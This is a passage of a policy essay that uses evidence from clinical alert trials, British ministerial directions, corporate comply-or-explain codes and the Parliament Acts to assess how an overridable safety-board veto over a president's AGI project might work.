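Most of the prompt's benefit disappeared after the researchers switched the interventions off, so eighteen months of giving reasons had apparently not formed a lasting habit. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent over the following year, while the control group's rate continued to fall, from 14.2 to 11.8 per cent. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Only the peer comparison group,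 at 6.3 per cent, still did significantly better than the controls. The researchers suggested that clinicians quickly notice when a prompt stops appearing, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

### Mixed results in other trials

The pilot, with 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, had found no effect from the prompt. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2 to 4.7 per cent among clinicians who had to give reasons and from 29.4 to 5.9 per cent among those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out that the prompt halved or doubled the odds of inappropriate prescribing. Persell and colleagues suspected that clinicians in every group prescribed less because they knew researchers were watching, or because they talked to each other.

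The pilot's researchers also checked whether clinicians were hiding unnecessary prescriptions by changing the diagnosis, such as by recording a cold as sinusitis, for which an antibiotic may be appropriate. They compared the mix of diagnoses before and during the trial and found no sign of this. However, the clinicians were volunteers, received up to $300 a month for taking part, and had little at stake in any one prescription.

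A larger trial with opioid painkillers gave an uncertain result. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) studied 22,616 patients with acute pain at 48 practices. Every practice had an alert that showed the guideline, and half the practices also required clinicians to justify opioid prescriptions in writing. After adjustment, the odds of an opioid prescription were 26 per cent lower at the practices that required a justification, but the confidence interval ran from 54 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Monthly emails comparing clinicians with their colleagues reduced the odds by a statistically significant 40 per cent.

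One difference between the opioid and antibiotic prompts matters for drafting an override clause. Clinicians could leave the opioid prompt's justification box empty without any mark on the record, because officials who governed the health systems' software had asked the researchers not to record missing justifications. This may have weakened the prompt, although the trial cannot show that it did. Opioid prescribing was already rare, at 4.2 per cent of control patients, which left little room for improvement.

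Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, restored the default sentence and found clearer effects. Their trial covered 371 clinicians at 60 practices. One alert warned of the harms of a blood test for prostate cancer in men aged 76 and over, for whom the test often does more harm than good. It also told clinicians that most of their colleagues rarely ordered the test, and asked those who went ahead for a reason. Over 18 months, annual testing rose by 8.2 per 100 patients in the control practices and hardly changed in the practices with the alert, an estimated difference of 8.7. A similar alert reduced urine tests without a specific reason by 5.5 per 100.

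A third alert, about overtreatment of diabetes, included warnings but no prompt for a reason, and reduced overtreatment by only 1.4 per 100 patients. That fits the idea that written reasons make alerts more effective. But changing a patient's long-term medicine is also harder than skipping a test, and the trial did not randomly vary whether an alert included a prompt for a reason.

The result for urine tests has another weakness. The researchers counted a test as unjustified if the patient's record had no diagnostic code that could explain it, so clinicians could improve their figures by recording symptoms more fully while ordering the same tests. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that they could not completely separate better recording from a real drop in unjustified tests. A count of justified overrides would have the same problem if a president's staff simply became better at filling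 in the form.

HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that prostate testing rose again in the year after the researchers removed these alerts, while urine testing stayed lower than in the control group. The researchers recommended leaving such alerts in place, or showing them less often so that clinicians don't tire of them.

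### Blocking the order

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger obstacle at two Philadelphia hospitals. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned to warn the prescriber, or to what they called a "nearly hard stop".

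The nearly hard stop was a message that the computer could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past it by entering in the order that its purpose was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by calling the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the hospitals, calls the method "deliberately inconvenient". The design was closer to an overridable veto than to a hard stop, although clinicians could certify the pneumonia exception themselves.

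Clinicians gave up the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57 per cent) in the blocked group and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group. The block therefore stopped orders about four times as often as a warning did, though clinicians still got past it in more than two in five cases.

The trial ended about a month early because four patients in the blocked group had to wait for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the patients came to harm, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm".

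The hospitals' ethics board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The board allowed the trial only if somebody monitored the patients, and this monitoring revealed the delays.

The figure of 57 per cent somewhat overstates the block's success, because Strom's team counted a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. A patient who needed the combination and waited three days for it would presumably have counted as a success too. Penn Medicine notes that about 300 of the hospitals' patients received both drugs each year, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

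The early ending also shows how an institution can come to abolish a strong safety gate. The ethics board could identify the four patients who had waited, but nobody could identify those who would have bled without the block, and the trial did not measure how many there were. A president would likewise see the training runs an AI safety board delayed more easily than the accidents it prevented. A quicker route for urgent cases or a longer list of accepted exceptions might have prevented the delays in Philadelphia, but the trial tested only one version of the block.

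An obstacle has to be more than a click to have any effect, judging by a companion trial in the same period. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a standard alert, which clinicians could ignore, with one that required a response, for orders that combined warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians dropped the order after 25 per cent of the alerts that required a response and 28 per cent of those that did not, so the extra step achieved nothing. Requiring a president's signature to override a safety veto would probably achieve nothing either if signing were as easy as dismissing an alert.

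### How often doctors override ordinary warnings

Outside such trials, doctors override most of the warnings they see. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about dangerous drug interactions. They estimated that clinicians override 80 per cent of these alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55 to 96 per cent. About one alert in five is therefore not overridden, which happens to be the same share as in the cost model's starting example.

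An override can be correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, some of which had pharmacists or doctors judge the overrides afterwards. For drug allergy alerts, they approved at least 63 per cent of the overrides in every study that reported a figure. For drug interaction alerts, the approved share ranged from zero to 95 per cent. All five studies that looked at harm to patients found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

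Doctors mostly gave stock phrases as their reasons. The two most common in Poly and colleagues' review were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". A president who has overridden ten refusals without an accident could use the second to justify another override. That reasoning is often sound in medicine, where the same patient may have taken the same drugs for years, but it is a poorer guide to AI, because each new model may be more capable than those that caused no harm. The equivalent of "will monitor" is a promise to watch a training run closely, which is worth little unless somebody checks that the monitoring happens.

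False alarms are the most natural explanation for such high override rates. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss true alarms as well. The number of alerts also seems to add to the problem. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per visit. Clinicians also accept more warnings when the software ranks them by severity.

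The evidence on repetition is weaker. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts at Sanford Health, an American hospital system, about painkillers unsuited to a patient's genes. The alerts that clinicians overrode had appeared slightly more often than the others. Clinicians may have become habituated to them, but the software showed alerts both when a clinician entered an order and when the clinician signed it. A clinician determined to prescribe the drug would therefore see more alerts even if repetition had no effect.

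Researchers often attribute high override rates to "alert fatigue", the medical term for something close to habituation, without testing whether it is the cause. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found a method for measuring it in only one. A clinician who overrides nine alerts in ten may be tired of them, or may be judging correctly that nine in ten are irrelevant. Ray and colleagues recommend looking instead for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. For a safety board, that would mean checking whether a president was accepting refusals less often even though their quality had not changed, which is much harder than counting overrides.

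Reducing the number of alerts may not be enough to lower override rates. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found an override rate of 90 per cent, even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. A planned trial, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, will require clinicians to justify risky opioid prescriptions only for patients with an elevated risk of overdose.

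Even warnings that doctors usually override can be worth having. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported some improvement in prescribing. A high override rate therefore does not show that an overridable veto is useless. Its value depends on which warnings people follow, and whether they would have ignored those warnings as plain advice.

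### Reasons given before a decision and after it

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on when having to justify a decision makes people think better. They found that it often does not help and can make thinking worse. It helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached the decision, not only about the outcome.

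A 1983 experiment by Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they must justify a decision. Participants read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. This bias disappeared among participants who learned of the requirement before reading the evidence, but not among those who learned of it afterward, presumably because they had already interpreted the evidence based on their first impressions.

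When asked for reasons, people who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it. In a 1989 experiment on political opinions, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found that participants who stated their views first and then had to justify them became more rigid and thought up more arguments for their side. Participants who knew what their audience believed had the easier option of moving their stated views towards the audience's.

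This research suggests that an override form can encourage either careful thought or rationalisation. The antibiotic prompt fell somewhere between the two experimental conditions. It appeared after the clinician had chosen a drug but before the order was final, when the choice was still quick to change. Clinicians who had seen the prompt a few times could also anticipate it before choosing.

However, the prompt may have reduced prescriptions because clinicians worried about their reputations, rather than because they thought more carefully. Persell and colleagues based it partly on evidence that accountability improves decisions and partly on the expectation that clinicians would not want colleagues to see them ignoring a guideline. The trials measured prescriptions, so they cannot separate the two effects. If concern for reputation caused most of the reduction, the prompt deterred clinicians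 the way Katyal expects reports to Congress to deter presidents, and its effect would depend on who could see the record.

### From doctors to a president

A president would face far fewer refusals than a doctor faces warnings, so a safety board that refused a handful of steps a year could hardly cause fatigue through volume. It could still cause fatigue through apparent false alarms, because even correct refusals would often look needless afterwards.

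The small number of refusals also makes it almost impossible to find out whether the veto works. Strom's team needed 342 alerts and a control group to measure the effect of their block. With ten refusals and one president at a time, nobody could tell whether the veto had stopped half of the dangerous steps or the board had happened to refuse steps the president did not much want.

The difference in stakes limits what anyone can infer from the size of the effects. A doctor who doesn't prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic loses little, except perhaps the patient's satisfaction, so the small effort of writing a reason could be enough to deter the prescription. That effort would not stop a president in a race. The trials are therefore better evidence about routine steps that the project could easily postpone than about decisions in a crisis.

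The prompt made doctors who wanted to prescribe think of a reason and type it themselves. A president can ask lawyers to draft the justification, which takes almost no effort and leaves the thinking to people whose job is to defend a decision already made. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest instead telling the president in advance that the board will ask questions, and requiring the president to answer them in person before deciding. No experiment has tested this on a head of government, and a president with a firm view might treat the meeting as a formality.

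Finding a suitable audience for those answers is harder still. Clinicians knew that colleagues could read what they wrote, and most also had superiors, but a president has none. The likely readers are the board, whose opinion the president has just rejected, and a few members of Congress, whose views the president can usually guess from their party. Accountability works best when the audience is well informed and its views are unknown to the person answering to it, and neither group meets both conditions. Independent experts whom the president did not choose might be a better audience, if the law gave them access to the secret evidence.

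Peer comparison, the only intervention in the antibiotic trial with a lasting effect, has no clear equivalent for a president. There is no group of presidents running AGI projects whose override rates could be compared in a monthly email. Comparison with predecessors would not be possible for years, and a president might not see a low override rate as good performance.

Strom's block is easier to imagine in an AGI project because it stopped the order until the clinician did something inconvenient, and so did not depend mainly on shame or on an attentive reader. A project could similarly keep its computers locked after a refusal until someone outside the president's staff had received the override and unlocked them. But a president might well be able to replace that person, whereas the clinicians in Philadelphia could not rewrite the hospital's software.

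## Written overrides in British government and comply-or-explain rules for companies

In Britain, when the most senior official in a department refuses to approve some spending, the minister can order it anyway by signing a letter called a ministerial direction. Counts of these letters go back to 1990. They concern public money rather than safety, but ministers are a closer match for a president than doctors are, because they are politicians with careers to protect.

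### The steps of a ministerial direction

Every British government department has an accounting officer, usually the permanent secretary (the civil servant who runs the department), who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, sets four standards for this spending. Regularity means the spending has a legal basis, Parliament's authority and the Treasury's consent. Propriety means it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's control over money. Value for money is judged against the alternatives, including doing nothing. Feasibility means the department can carry out the proposal accurately, sustainably and on time.

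If a proposal fails one of these standards, the accounting officer first looks for a way to change it. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a direction and say which standard the proposal fails. The minister can give the direction orally but has to confirm it promptly in writing. The officer must then carry out the direction "without further ado". Freeguard (2015) of the Institute for Government, a think tank, explains that the minister bears responsibility for the decision.

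The officer also has to send both letters promptly to a Treasury official and to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. Two parliamentary committees, the Public Accounts Committee and the one that covers the department, also receive them. The government publishes the letters on its website unless there is a public interest in keeping them secret.

This is an overridable veto, and it is more tightly drafted than most. The spending stays stopped until the minister issues a direction, and except in unusual cases only the department's senior minister can issue one. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) rules out blanket directions and does not let a minister direct officials in other departments. If the policy grows or circumstances change, the accounting officer has to consider whether it needs a new direction.

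But the procedure has no waiting period, so a minister can sign within hours of the request, and Parliament usually finds out afterwards. In the cost model, the delay cost D is close to zero, so almost all the deterrence has to come from the political cost C.

A direction cannot override some refusals, because it does not make unlawful spending lawful. Some statutes require the Treasury's explicit consent, and spending without it is unlawful even if the minister has ordered it. The Treasury can't fix the breach by consenting later, as it can for some other kinds of spending, so the minister in charge has almost no way to proceed without that consent. An AGI statute could similarly let the president override the board's judgement of a safety case but not, for example, a ban on training a model whose weights the project has failed to secure.

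### How many directions ministers have issued

Ministers issued only 25 directions in the 1990s, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, with never more than five in one year and none in 1994 or 1996. Freeguard puts the total at 55 by mid-2015, including 14 at the Ministry of Defence and 12 at the business department and its predecessors. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021) reports seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020.

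By April 2024 the total since 1990 had reached 104. At least two more have followed, one on British Steel in April 2025 and one on the departure of the country's top civil servant in February 2026.

| Period | Directions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 2000 to mid-2015 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Mid-2015 to 2017 | About 6 | 2.4 |
| 2018–2019 | 12 | 6 |
| 2020 | 19 | 19 |
| 2021 to April 2024 | About 12 | 3.6 |

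Some of these figures are approximate because they come from subtracting one published total from another. For instance, *Why did HMRC’s Jim Harra challenge the Chancellor’s spending plans?*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, counted 88 directions partway through 2020, including 15 from that year, which leaves 73 for the previous three decades. Published counts also differ slightly, with Civil Service World listing five directions for 1992, for example, and Hansard four.

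The grounds for a direction have changed too. Value for money became a standard in its own right only in the 1990s, replacing a looser duty to be "prudent and economical". The government added feasibility in 2011, and no accounting officer used it until 2018. Part of any increase in directions could therefore come from officials having more grounds to object.

### Habit or emergency in 2020

The jump in directions in 2020 seems to have come more from the pandemic, which produced many schemes that no careful official could certify, than from a habit of overriding officials that ministers had formed while preparing for Brexit. *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* (Durrant, 2021) counts 14 directions that concerned Covid-19, which leaves five on everything else, the same number as in the whole of 2019.

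The following years are also evidence against habituation, at least in its strong form. If each override had reduced the penalty for the next one by a fifth, as in the model's example, 19 in a single year should have left ministers with almost nothing to fear from signing more. Instead the rate fell to between three and four a year, higher than in the early 2000s but lower than in 2018 and 2019.

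The fall is not conclusive, because the number of directions also depends on how often officials object, and nobody publishes that figure. Accounting officers who had watched ministers overrule their colleagues 19 times might have objected less often afterwards, which would also have lowered the count.

Habituation can also mean that people take less notice of each override. Durrant warned that each direction was at risk of "getting lost in the noise", and Civil Service World reported the Institute for Government's finding that individual directions were attracting less attention than in earlier years. Six directions, all from the business secretary Alok Sharma, came out in June 2020 alone. A committee that could spend a hearing on one direction in a quiet year could hardly do so for every direction in 2020. The political deterrent to overrides therefore probably weakened during the emergency,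 and an emergency is when an AGI project would most need it.

Directions have become more acceptable over the longer term. Gus O'Donnell, who headed the civil service until 2011, called them the "nuclear option". Soon afterwards, Francis Maude, a Cabinet minister, argued that officials should feel freer to ask for them and ministers more relaxed about giving them. Before Britain left the European Union, the Treasury wrote to departments explaining when they could use directions to spend money ahead of the necessary legislation. It added that a single direction could cover several areas of spending, so the number of directions in those years may understate how much ministers were overriding officials.

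The Treasury waived other controls during the pandemic without any directions. In March 2020 it let accounting officers commit to urgent Covid spending below £10 million even if they were unsure they had the budget for it, provided that the spending was not novel or contentious. It also gave advance consent for paying suppliers early, which was meant to last two months but ran until the end of October. Under HM Treasury's current crisis guidance, spending that is novel at the start of a long crisis may stop being novel once it is established, so departments can approve it themselves. That may be sensible for grants to businesses, but if a safety board applied the same reasoning to training runs, later dangerous runs would need less approval than the first.

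### Directions that officials wanted

A minister can issue a direction even when the official agrees with the decision. In April 2025 the Chinese owners of British Steel planned to immediately close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which are very hard to restart once they have cooled. *British Steel* (Markson, 2025) describes how the business department's permanent secretary, Gareth Davies, agreed that the government should take control. But Davies had no reliable figures for operating costs or revenues and no time to get them, so he could not certify value for money or feasibility. The minister, Jonathan Reynolds, signed a direction that noted their agreement.

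Jim Harra, the head of the tax authority, took a similar position in 2020 on a bonus for firms that kept their staff. ICAEW reports that Harra accepted the "sound policy rationale" but could not confirm that the scheme, which might cost £9.3 billion, would be value for money. The government withdrew the bonus that November before paying any firms.

Hastings-Woodhouse expects an AGI project to have the same difficulty with its safety cases. The signed form would then be the same whether the board meant "we cannot show that this is safe" or "we think this is dangerous". Readers would learn to treat both as a formality unless the board had to say which it meant. Davies made this distinction, writing that the rescue was not necessarily unfeasible or poor value, but that the evidence was missing.

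The direction of February 2026 shows how little thought a minister may need to put into issuing one. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, wanted to give a severance package to Chris Wormald, the outgoing Cabinet Secretary. Little (2026), in *Letter from Cat Little CB Civil Service Chief Operating Officer*, asked for a direction on two grounds. Wormald's job included managing permanent secretaries, so Little had a conflict of interest in approving the payment, and there was not enough information to judge its value for money. The letter then suggested considerations the prime minister could take into account, including "the prevention of distraction from the effective operation of Government".

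Starmer (2026), in *Letter from the Prime Minister to Cat Little CB*, repeated those considerations almost word for word, added that they satisfied the public interest, and told Little to proceed. Both letters carry the same date, and the Cabinet Office published them that day in *Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction* (2026). Anyone could see who had made the decision, but Starmer's letter gave no reasons beyond those Little had already listed. A president's staff could answer a safety board in the same way, particularly if the board's own letter had listed the arguments for going ahead.

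### What followed when ministers went ahead

Some of the best-known directions turned out badly. In 2015 ministers directed officials to pay £3 million to the charity Kids Company, which closed within days of receiving it. Another direction supported the Garden Bridge, a planned footbridge over the Thames that cost the public about £43 million and was never built. In 2018 the education department's permanent secretary worried that the department was introducing T-levels, a set of technical qualifications, too quickly. *Ministerial Directions*, a collection of examples on a website about the civil service, notes that only 1,029 students started T-levels in 2020 and that the government later delayed several more of the qualifications.

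Other directions look better in hindsight. Durrant gives the example of Alistair Darling, who as chancellor in 2008 guaranteed British savings in Icelandic banks. This was poor value for the Treasury but probably right for a country in a banking panic. People remember the failures more readily, so a list of famous directions is weak evidence of how often the officials were right.

A veto also protects only against the dangers that its grounds cover. One of the 2020 directions was for Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals during the pandemic. The accounting officer objected on financial grounds. The more serious complaint was that filling restaurants would spread the virus, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, later told the Covid inquiry that the scientists had not seen the scheme before ministers announced it. The procedure worked as designed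 but did not cover the main risk. Similarly, a board limited to technical safety could approve a model's training when the main danger was how the government meant to use the model.

### Secret directions

An AGI project would have to keep many of its overrides secret, and ministerial directions have a procedure for that. If the accounting officer judges that publishing the letters would be against the public interest, they are not put on the website. The officer still sends them to the auditors and the Treasury, and has to explain when the need for secrecy is likely to end. In Parliament, the letters go to the chairs of the two committees, according to a government answer in the House of Lords reprinted by the website Parallel Parliament.

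That means a few people, including some outside the government, learn of a secret override. The chairs could question the accounting officer in private, but they could not take the matter to the press or the voters, and a chair from the minister's own party might not want to.

Nobody outside this circle can tell how often ministers use the secret route. In February 2026 ministers were asked in Parliament whether they had issued any confidential directions since Labour took office in July 2024. In his reply of 2 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026), Treasury minister James Murray pointed to the published directions and said that the government does not publish information on confidential ones. His refusal is not evidence that any existed. But a count would have revealed no secrets about any particular decision, and without one the public can't check whether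 overrides are becoming more common. A statute for an AGI project could require the government to publish an annual count, even if every letter stayed classified.

Ministers have also delayed publication for less convincing reasons. The government's list, *Ministerial Directions*, dates the presumption of publication to 2011. Yet Freeguard found that a direction Vince Cable gave in January 2015 did not appear until July, after a general election. Durrant gives two later examples, a direction on the Garden Bridge and one on refusing to settle a court case with a sacked adviser. He argues that potential embarrassment does not justify delay.

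### The Pergau dam

The most thoroughly documented ministerial direction concerned the Pergau dam, a hydroelectric scheme in northern Malaysia. Prospect's *No minister what ministerial directions tell us about how government works* lists it among the first since 1990. In 1988, while Britain was negotiating a large arms sale to Malaysia, the defence secretary, George Younger, signed a protocol that linked the sale to aid. In March 1989 the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered Malaysia money for the dam. The offer was based on a price of £316 million, which the British builders raised to £397 million within weeks.

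Economists at the Overseas Development Administration, the part of the Foreign Office that ran the aid budget, then examined the scheme properly. They concluded that gas-fired power stations would supply cheaper electricity for years, and that building the dam so early would cost Malaysian consumers an extra sum of more than £100 million. In February 1991 Tim Lankester, the administration's permanent secretary, formally objected that the dam was not an economical use of aid.

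The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, thought breaking a prime minister's promise would do more damage to Britain than funding an uneconomic dam. John Major, who had by then replaced Thatcher, agreed. Hurd signed the direction in July 1991, and Lankester had to release the aid, which came to £234 million.

For more than two years the override did little visible political damage. Then the National Audit Office reported on the dam in October 1993, and Lankester gave evidence to the Public Accounts Committee the following January. The press took up the dam's link with arms sales. The coverage so angered Malaysia's government that it barred British companies from new public contracts for several months, which harmed the trade that the aid was supposed to help.

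The World Development Movement, an anti-poverty campaign group, then took the government to court, and in November 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. The Overseas Development and Co-operation Act 1980 allowed grants for promoting a country's development, and the judges held that a project so economically unsound did not qualify. Neither Lankester nor Hurd had treated the dispute as a question of law, but Lankester's written objection became part of the evidence against Hurd, who had overruled it.

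The government did not appeal. It honoured its commitment to Malaysia with money from outside the aid budget, and the builders, already at work, finished the dam. The International Development Act 2002 later required most British aid to be aimed at reducing poverty, which made another deal like Pergau much harder.

Attribution worked as its supporters say it does. The papers showed that the official had objected, on what grounds, and which minister had gone ahead. Auditors, a committee, a court and eventually Parliament could all use them, and the campaigners probably could not have won without them. However, Hurd suffered only modest consequences, remaining foreign secretary until he stepped down in July 1995. Thatcher, who had made the promise, had left office before the override.

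The record came too late to stop the dam. The audit appeared 27 months after the direction, the ruling after 40 months, and the new Act after more than ten years. An AGI project could train and deploy several generations of models in 40 months. Prompt notice to Parliament, which the rules now require, would shorten the first of these delays but not the time it takes to hold an inquiry or win a case. Five months passed between Lankester's objection and Hurd's signature, longer than most waiting periods anyone would propose for AI, but the delay made no difference because no one outside the government knew about the dispute.

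The veto also came too late. Thatcher had made the offer two years before Lankester objected, so Hurd had to decide whether to break a promise, which is harder than deciding whether to make one. Asking for reasons after the commitment mostly produced a defence of it, as in the experiments on accountability. A safety board would be in Lankester's position if it first voted after the chips were installed and the president had announced the training run.

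### Objections that made ministers retreat

Ministers who give way after a warning never sign a direction, so the count of directions leaves out the veto's successes. Durrant writes that ministers warned about poor value or doubtful feasibility will normally choose another option. Former officials have said that the threat of asking for a direction can make a minister think more carefully. The 73 directions signed up to 2019 could mean, for example, that officials objected 73 times and failed every time, or that they objected 365 times and ministers gave way in 292 cases, or 80 per cent.

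A lack of written directions can also mean that officials did not object to risky projects. The National Audit Office (2016), in *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money*, found that accounting officers had failed to ask for directions on several projects with serious risks to value for money. One was FiReControl, a plan to replace local fire service control rooms in England with regional centres, which the government cancelled in 2010 after wasting at least £469 million. The auditors thought officials lacked the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because they believed doing so would damage their careers.

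This is Katyal's worry about officials who expect to be overruled, except that here officials feared being thought disloyal. A direction gives them a reason to object despite that fear, since an expert quoted by Civil Service World described it as the permanent secretary's protection when appearing before a committee. In the case of FiReControl, officials still kept quiet.

The Treasury's rules offer a partial remedy. Accounting officers must assess each of the government's major projects against the four standards and publish a summary, whether or not they ask for a direction. They may also publish a summary when the risks remain high but they have decided not to object. Similarly, if a safety board had to disclose its reasons for approvals, at least to a committee with security clearance, readers could tell whether the board was satisfied or had given up objecting.

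### Comply or explain

Listed companies in Britain follow a weaker rule, under which they give reasons but don't need a superior's signature. It comes from a committee chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury, which the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up in 1991 after several companies with healthy-looking accounts suddenly collapsed. The Cadbury report (1992) contained a short code of good practice for company boards. Under the code, no individual should have unchecked power, which usually meant separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and boards should have enough independent directors and an audit committee.

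The code was voluntary, but the Stock Exchange would require each listed company to state in its annual report whether it had complied, and to give reasons wherever it had not. Cadbury's committee preferred this to a law because it expected companies to obey the letter of a statute and ignore its purpose. It also wanted to leave room for companies whose circumstances differed. Later versions of the code, which the Financial Reporting Council now maintains, keep the same mechanism.

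Shareholders are supposed to punish weak reasons by complaining to the board, voting against directors or selling their shares. Large investors put pressure on the retailer Marks & Spencer after it broke the code in 2008 by making its chief executive, Stuart Rose, chairman as well. They objected publicly, and the company wrote to shareholders to explain itself. Many were not satisfied, and at the annual meeting in 2009 nearly two-fifths of the votes supported a resolution to appoint an independent chairman within a year. The resolution fell well short of the three-quarters it needed, but a new chief executive took over in 2010.

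Most departures from the code are less prominent. An investor with a small stake in each of several hundred companies gains little from reading every explanation, and would share any benefit from a complaint with the other shareholders. The listing rules require a company to publish its statement, but no regulator decides whether the reasons are good enough.

### The quality of companies' explanations

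Companies' explanations were often poor. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, followed 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Companies increasingly complied with the code, but those that departed from it frequently gave standard explanations from which shareholders could learn little about the company's circumstances. RiskMetrics Group (2009), in a study of similar codes across the European Union for the European Commission, judged that companies had not adequately explained more than 60 per cent of their departures from the recommendations.

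Shareholders seem to have tolerated this as long as they were making money. In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) looked at large British companies that repeatedly departed from the code, and suggested that investors judged the departures by financial performance rather than by the explanations. People could excuse a president's repeated overrides in the same way if no accident followed, though the absence of accidents would be weaker evidence than a run of profits.

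Yet compliance rose over the years that Arcot and colleagues studied, whereas habituation should have lowered it. Boards evidently did not learn from one another's weak explanations that they could ignore the code. One possible reason is that most of the code was easy to comply with, so even a small risk of a quarrel with investors was enough to persuade boards to comply. In the cost model, these easy provisions are the steps with a low B. Some boards may also have complied only superficially, by appointing directors who met the definition of independence but seldom challenged anyone.

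Arcot and Bruno (2007), in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, found that companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons of their own outperformed the rest, including those that complied fully. The companies may have differed in other ways, so the departures did not necessarily cause the better performance. Still, the finding suggests that someone who reads a company's explanation can use it to tell sensible exceptions from careless ones.

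The Financial Reporting Council (2021), in *Improving the Quality of 'Comply or Explain' Reporting*, complained that some companies claimed full compliance when their own reports showed otherwise. It asked companies that don't comply to describe their situation, give a convincing rationale, consider the risks and how to reduce them, and say when they intend to comply. Most of this would also apply to a president's override of a safety board. Requiring a date for returning to the rule would be especially useful, because it would also be the override's expiry date, and a committee could check it without understanding the technology.

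## Two legislative overrides: the House of Lords' delay and Canada's notwithstanding clause

British ministers can sign a direction within hours, so the number of directions is not evidence about waiting periods. Few companies say when they will return to the code. Legislatures, however, have publicly used both waiting periods and expiry dates for decades. In Britain, the elected House of Commons can pass most laws without the consent of the unelected House of Lords after waiting about a year. In Canada, a legislature can apply a law despite certain constitutional rights, but only for five years at a time.

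### How the Lords' veto became a delay

Until 1911 the Lords could permanently block any bill. In 1909 they rejected the Liberal government's budget, which taxed land and high incomes. The government fought two elections during the dispute and then threatened to create hundreds of new lords to outvote the old ones. The Lords accepted the Parliament Act 1911, which reduced their veto to a delay. The cost model predicts a similar outcome for a hard stop that blocks something a government badly wants.

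Under the 1911 Act, the Commons had to pass the same bill in three successive parliamentary sessions, which each last about a year (Hansard Society, 2024). UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1949* describes how Clement Attlee's Labour government cut this requirement from three sessions over two years to two sessions over one year. Labour feared that the Lords would reject its plan to nationalise the iron and steel industry.

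A government that wants to use the procedure today introduces its bill in the Commons, passes it there and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the session ends. If the Lords reject the bill, or insist on changes that the Commons won't accept, the Commons passes an identical bill in the next session and sends it to the Lords again. At least a year must pass between the Commons' vote on the principle of the bill in the first session and its final vote in the second. If the Lords again refuse to pass the bill, it goes to the monarch for approval without their consent.

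The extra delay can be short because the year starts with that early Commons vote, not with the Lords' refusal. In November 1998 the Lords refused for the last time that session to accept a new voting system for European Parliament elections. The bill became law in January 1999 because most of the required year had already passed. An override clause for an AGI project could lose most of its waiting period the same way if the period began when the project applied to the board.

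The length of the delay depends on the type of bill. According to UK Parliament, the Lords can delay bills on taxes and public spending for only a month and cannot amend them. Bills to prolong the life of a Parliament are exempt from the Parliament Acts, so the Lords can still veto a government's attempt to postpone an election. Ministers can't shorten the delay by reclassifying a bill as a tax bill, because the Speaker of the Commons decides which bills qualify, and no court can question that decision.

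### The seven Acts passed without the Lords

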